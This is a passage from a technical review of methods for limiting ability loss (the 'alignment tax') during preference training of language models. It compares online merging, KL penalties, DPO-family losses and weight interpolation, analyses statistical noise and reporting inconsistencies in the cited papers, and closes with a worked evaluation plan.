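Every method should start from the same SFT model and train on the same data with the same reward. The choice of data alone can greatly change how much a model forgets. For its DPO experiments, *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* grouped preference pairs by how strongly the starting model already favoured one of the two answers, then trained a policy on each group. Two of these policies each gained 3.33 points of preference accuracy, but the one trained on the pairs where the starting model's leaning was weakest lost 0.08 points of general ability, while the other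 lost 0.84.

A fair comparison also requires tuning each method equally. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight offline preference losses, using at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each. Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, originally had no $\beta$. Adding one and tuning it raised the win rate on Reddit summaries by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. Developers would therefore have learned little about the losses themselves by comparing the original versions.

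Tuning effort is best measured in training runs. If each hyperparameter is tried at three values, online merging takes 27 runs to cover every combination of learning rate, reserve rate and merging weight, while a KL penalty takes nine to cover learning rate and $\beta$. Online merging therefore has more chances to get a high score by luck.

Each method also needs more than one result, because a policy that scores higher on preference and lower on mathematics than another may just have a weaker anchor. Training with each method at several anchor strengths gives a curve of preference against each ability, which lets the developer compare methods at the same loss of ability. The gap between methods can also vary along the curve. When He and colleagues added a second KL penalty to PPO, the modified version's lead over ordinary PPO widened as the policies moved further from the SFT model, so a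 test at low KL would have found little difference.

Repeated runs show how much of a difference is due to chance, but only if changing the random seed changes the run. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that the training code never passed its random seed to the PyTorch component that orders the data. Three DPO runs with different seeds all scored exactly 51.18% on the GSM8K mathematics test. After the fix, three runs averaged 49.08%, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. Identical final losses across seeds are an easily checked sign of this bug.

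Finally, preference and retained abilities need separate tests, with enough questions in each. If two models score $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For scores near 50%, this is about 4.5 percentage points with 250 questions and one point with 5,000.

### Online merging on three models

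Lu and colleagues compared their two online merging optimisers with eight other methods on three models, all trained by DPO on UltraFeedback. The table gives the gains of OnDARE, the version that keeps random entries of each update, over ordinary AdamW.

| Model | Average over seven abilities | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | +0.5 | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | +1.1 | +0.12 | +0.28 |
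| LLaMA-3-8B | +1.3 | +0.19 | +1.57 or +0.84 |

The last figure is uncertain because the paper's results are inconsistent. In the main table and the text, OnDARE gains 1.57 points, but in the appendix it scores 24.94, only 0.84 above AdamW, and OnTIES has the larger gain. The main table also has an extra number in the row for ChildTuning on Qwen1.5-7B, which shifts the later entries by one column. ChildTuning's average appears to rise by 2.5 points there, but the appendix shows a loss of 0.1.

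Lu and colleagues report that grading noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05 on MT-Bench and 0.5 on AlpacaEval. The noise in a difference between two scores is $\sqrt2$ times as large, or about 0.07 on MT-Bench and 0.7 on AlpacaEval. All three MT-Bench differences are positive, at 3.4, 1.7 and 2.7 times this noise, so grading noise alone is unlikely to explain them. On AlpacaEval, the gains for the Qwen models are well within the noise. The gain for LLaMA is 2.2 times the noise using the scores in the main table and 1.2 times using those in the appendix.

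Besides grading noise, scores vary by chance with the choice of test prompts and the training run. For policies with AlpacaEval win rates of 23% to 28%, Gorbatovski and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.8 points, or about 1.1 points for the difference between two policies. With that error, even a gain of 1.57 points is only 1.4 standard errors. Lu and colleagues report one score per method and model, with no repeated training runs.

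A KL penalty with a tuned $\beta$ is a stronger baseline than AdamW with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1. OnDARE beat the tuned penalty on all three models, by 0.1, 1.0 and 0.3 points in average score and by 0.24, 0.35 and 0.11 on MT-Bench. On Qwen1.5-7B, however, tuning $\beta$ raised the average by 0.1 but lowered MT-Bench by 0.23. Lu and colleagues may have chosen $\beta$ by the average, which would understate how well the penalty can do on preference. Full curves for both methods would have avoided this problem.

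### Where the gains in ability come from

The next table shows how each score changed from the starting model, in percentage points.

| Ability | Qwen 1.8B, AdamW | Qwen 1.8B, OnDARE | Qwen 7B, AdamW | Qwen 7B, OnDARE | LLaMA 8B, AdamW | LLaMA 8B, OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.5 | −0.8 | +3.8 | +3.9 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Coding | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Instruction following | 0.0 | +1.1 | +3.7 | +6.0 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
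| Reading comprehension | −1.4 | +3.5 | +2.7 | +3.4 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Knowledge | +0.1 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Agent tasks | −3.3 | −5.0 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +4.4 |
| Avoiding code-switching | +3.3 | +3.7 | −3.3 | +0.8 | −0.4 | +6.2 |
| Average | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 | +2.2 | +0.3 | +1.6 |

Ordinary AdamW did not lower the average on any of the three models, so by this measure there was no alignment tax. Some individual abilities did decline. On Qwen1.5-7B, OnDARE recovered nearly all the loss in coding and all the loss from code-switching (slipping into another language). On Qwen1.5-1.8B, it reversed the loss in reading comprehension but worsened the loss on agent tasks. On LLaMA, where AdamW had done almost no harm, OnDARE lowered the coding score by 1.5 points.

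OnDARE's lead over AdamW also comes from different abilities on different models. On the smaller Qwen model, it comes mainly from reading comprehension, which Lu and colleagues score by how many keywords from the correct answer appear in the reply. A longer reply can contain more keywords without being more accurate, so the lengths of the replies would help interpret this lead.

On LLaMA, code-switching accounts for about 70% of OnDARE's lead over AdamW. OnDARE's policy stayed in the right language on 117 of the 244 test queries and AdamW's on 101, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. By the formula above, the standard error is 4.5 points, so the difference is about 1.5 standard errors. A paired test could be more sensitive because both policies answered the same queries, but it would need the result for each query. Agent tasks account for most of the rest of the lead. Their scores are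 all multiples of 1/342, so the gain of 2.9 points corresponds to ten tasks, with a standard error of 3.8 points. Gains and losses on the other five abilities almost cancel out.

The same calculation for all seven abilities gives a standard error of about one point for a difference in the average. None of the three gains clearly exceeds this on its own. Together they average 1.0 point, with a standard error of roughly 0.6, which is suggestive but not strong evidence.

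### What three models can show

The gain in the average from online merging is 0.5 points for the Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, 1.1 for the Qwen model with 7 billion, and 1.3 for LLaMA, which is close in size to the larger Qwen model. Online merging might work better on larger models, but only the two Qwen models allow a comparison of sizes within one family.

The starting models also differ in how they were trained. The two Qwen models had been through supervised fine-tuning only, whereas Meta had already trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on preferences, with methods that included PPO and DPO. If online merging raises the MT-Bench score by moving the weights in the direction of their earlier change from the base model, part of the gain on LLaMA may come from Meta's preference training. The comparison also leaves out any abilities lost during that training, because it measures only the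 additional loss.

A pattern across model families can easily arise by chance. Lu and colleagues tested seven other ways of restraining the policy as baselines, four during training and three by merging afterwards. All seven lowered the MT-Bench score relative to AdamW on Qwen1.5-7B, by 0.11 to 0.32, and raised it on LLaMA, by 0.01 to 0.18. The families may really differ, but all seven comparisons on each model use the same AdamW run, so a lucky AdamW score on Qwen and an unlucky one on LLaMA would produce much the same pattern. Repeating only the AdamW runs would help to distinguish the two explanations.

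### Which models each method has been tested on

| Method | Models | Training | Main baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text added to PPO | GPT-3, 1.3B to 175B | PPO | PPO alone, larger $\beta$ |
| Averaged reference (SALSA) | Gemma-2B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B | PPO | Frozen SFT reference |
| Moving reference in DPO (TR-DPO) | Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3 8B | DPO, IPO, KTO | The same losses with a frozen reference |
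| Reference resets | Pythia 1B and 2.8B, Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3B | GRPO | Fixed KL penalty, DPO |
| Gradient regularisation | Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3B | GRPO | Fixed KL penalty, resets |
| Two references (DAR) | Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | Weighted supervised loss | GRPO and other online methods |
| Wasserstein penalty | Gemma 2B and 7B, Qwen1.5-1.8B, CodeGemma 7B | PPO | KL and other divergences |
| Protected subspace (OGPSA) | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | SFT, DPO, SFT then DPO | Merging, LoRA, mixed data |
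| Online merging | Qwen1.5 1.8B and 7B, LLaMA-3-8B | DPO; also IPO and KTO on Qwen 7B | AdamW, tuned $\beta$, moving average, ChildTuning, LoRA, one-time merging |
| Interpolation with the starting model, including HMA | OpenLLaMA 3B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B | Rejection sampling, PPO, DPO | Early stopping, weight penalties, LoRA, replay, KL penalty |
| Interpolation of several policies (WARP) | Gemma 7B | REINFORCE | One policy, released models |
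| Interpolation with the base model | Gemma 3 1B to 27B, Qwen2.5 1.5B to 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | The developers' own post-training | The two models being mixed |

Apart from the GPT-3 experiments and interpolation on the larger Gemma 3 models, no policy in the table has more than 8 billion parameters (8B). No published test combines online merging or the protected subspace with PPO or GRPO, so their results provide little evidence about exploitation of a separate reward model.

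### Rankings that change with size

Li used one codebase to train Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K problems, with preference pairs built from the models' own answers. The comparison is relevant to anchoring because SimPO, unlike DPO, IPO and KTO, does not measure the policy against a reference model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
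| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO is the worst of the five training methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters. Much of this reversal occurs because the scoring counts an answer only if it appears in a set format, which also makes the 3B model seem worse than the 1.5B one. Under more flexible scoring, SimPO's lead over the supervised model at 7B shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.6, with scores of about 80.9% and 80.3%.

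Li also trained the 7B models with LoRA, but trained all the weights of the smaller models in the table. LoRA made little difference at 3B, so Li attributes the reversal to size. A 7B run without LoRA would test this directly. LoRA limits how much the weights change, and this may matter more for a method that has no reference model.

SimPO's poor results on small models may also come from its settings. Its loss takes the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, multiplies it by $\beta$ and subtracts a target margin $\gamma$. With Li's values of $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the averages must differ by 5 to reach the margin, which makes a typical token of the preferred answer about 150 times as probable as one of the rejected answer. Few pairs of sensible answers differ that much, so training keeps widening the gap.

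When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned every loss, SimPO was no longer an outlier. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to summarise Reddit posts and Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions.

| Loss | Uses a reference model | Compares the two answers | Win rate, summaries, 3B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Yes | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Yes | Yes | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | No | Yes | 91.6 | 21.5 |
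| ORPO | No | Yes | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Yes | No | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Yes | No | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Yes | No | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | No | No | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On summaries, seven of the eight losses are within 2.4 points of one another. On Arena-Hard, where the margins of error are about two points, every loss that depends on the gap between the two answers beats every loss that scores each answer separately. If the losses were sorted into these two groups at random, this result would occur once in 70 times. The same pattern appears with Mistral 7B, but results for Llama 3.2 3B on general instructions are mixed.

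Whether a loss uses a reference model does not explain the ranking. At 8 billion parameters, losses without a reference model did best among those that compare answers, but among losses that score each answer separately, the only one without a reference model did worst. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that using a reference model had no consistent effect on mathematics with Qwen2.5 at 7 and 14 billion parameters. They measured only preference, mathematics and KL, so the policies trained without a reference model may still have lost other abilities.

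Li tested whether training on school mathematics harmed other abilities, using three multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. At 1.5B parameters, the starting model averaged 59.3%, SimPO scored 59.0%, and a version of GRPO with no KL penalty scored 59.5%. At 7B, all the methods were within 0.71 points of one another. The training did so little harm to these abilities that we can't tell from these results which way of keeping the model close to its starting point protects them best.

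In a separate test at 1.5B, none of 19 variants beat DPO by a statistically significant amount over five seeds. This is limited evidence that the methods perform equally. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, and Li corrected the test for 19 comparisons. If a variant's scores vary as much as DPO's, the test can reliably detect only differences of roughly seven points or more, so ORPO's lead of 4.1 points could be real. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical training losses across all five seeds, so some of the repeated runs may not have been independent.

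How much an anchoring method helps can shrink or grow with model size. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiments, reference resets helped GRPO less on the larger model of each family. The larger models had higher win rates without resets, which left less room to improve. By contrast, gradient regularisation's lead over a KL penalty on general instructions was widest on the largest model. The Wasserstein penalty's lead over the KL penalty was smaller on Gemma-7B than on Gemma-2B.

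Hu and colleagues found that interpolation with the base model helped larger Gemma 3 models more. The best mixture beat the instruction-tuned model on MMLU-Pro by more than four points at 12B and 27B, but by almost nothing at the smallest sizes. The larger models were also less sensitive to the mixing ratio, and their best ratios settled at around 0.4 to 0.5.

Part of this trend reflects how much instruction tuning had lowered the models' scores. It raised Gemma 3's MMLU-Pro score by 3.0 points at 1B and 1.9 at 4B, but lowered it by 2.6 at 12B and 1.6 at 27B, so mixing in the base model could recover a loss only at the two larger sizes. The other four models were Qwen2.5 at three sizes and Llama 3.1 8B. For Llama on graduate-level science questions, a mixture with 70% of the instruction-tuned model scored 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the instruction-tuned one.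 The mixture's calibration error was 0.065, down from 0.320.

### Rankings that change with family

The alignment tax depends on the model family. When Sun and colleagues trained models for safety, ordinary DPO badly damaged instruction following in Llama 3.1 8B but hardly affected it in Qwen2.5 7B.

The overall ranking held across the two families. With supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, the protected subspace raised the average relative gain over ten benchmarks from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama and from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen. Averaged references also gave small gains of similar size on models from three families.

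Settings transfer between models less well than methods do. TR-DPO lost badly to ordinary DPO on Pythia 2.8B when it used the update rate that had worked on Llama 3 8B, although the task also changed. A developer who moves to a new model should therefore repeat the sweep over settings, even when keeping the same method.

### A worked test plan

Suppose a developer wants to know whether online merging or weight interpolation is better than a tuned KL penalty. Testing two model families at roughly the same two sizes, such as Qwen2.5 at 3B and 14B and Gemma 3 at 4B and 12B, can separate the effect of size from that of family. The developer fine-tunes all four base models on the same examples, so that each SFT delta contains only the weight changes from supervised training.

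| Stage | What to run | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Each base model once | 4 |
| KL penalty | Four values of $\beta$ and three learning rates on each model | 48 |
| Online merging | Three merging weights, two reserve rates and two learning rates on each model | 48 |
| Control | Online merging with $\alpha=0$, four reserve rates and three learning rates on each model | 48 |
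| Interpolation | Mixtures of the KL-penalised policies with their SFT models at $\eta=0.2$, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | 0 |
| Repeats | The best setting of each of the four methods, with five new seeds on each model | 80 |

All the runs use the same preference pairs and the DPO loss. The developer chooses settings on one set of questions and keeps another for the final test. Among the settings that lose no more than one point on any ability, the best is the one whose answers people, or a judge that did not label the training pairs, most often prefer to the SFT model's. Interpolation offers 48 candidates per model instead of 12, so it has more chances of a lucky score. The final test corrects for this by using new seeds and new questions.

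Every method uses the same five seeds for the repeats, which give the same order of data. For each seed, the developer subtracts the KL penalty's score from the other method's score. The other method passes on a model if the 95% interval for the difference in win rate lies above zero and the interval for the difference in each ability lies above −1 point.

Take five invented differences in win rate of 2.1, 0.4, 3.0, 1.6 and 1.9 points. Their mean is 1.8 and their standard deviation 0.94, so the interval is

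$$1.8\pm2.78\times\frac{0.94}{\sqrt5}=1.8\pm1.2$$

The interval for preference runs from 0.6 to 3.0, so the method passes on preference. If the differences in mathematics are −0.3, −1.1, 0.2, −0.8 and −0.5, the interval runs from −1.1 to 0.1, and the method narrowly fails. If five more seeds gave differences with the same mean and spread, the interval would narrow to −0.9 to −0.1, and the method would pass. The plan should specify in advance when to add seeds, because adding them until a method passes makes a false result more likely.

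Five seeds may be too few if training is less stable. Li's DPO and IPO scores imply a standard deviation of about 2.4 points for the difference between two runs. With five seeds, the interval would then extend three points on each side, and a real gain of two points would usually go undetected. These intervals cover only the variation between training runs. Resampling the test questions along with the seeds would also cover the uncertainty from the questions.

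If online merging passes on all four models and also beats the control, the developer has good reason to adopt it and to attribute the improvement to the SFT delta. If it beats the KL penalty but not the control, the developer can drop part of each update without storing the delta. If it passes on only one family, the developer should use it only there. If it passes only at the smaller sizes, the KL penalty remains the safer choice for a large model. Before choosing a method for a model larger than any in the plan, the developer should compare the two best methods again on that model.
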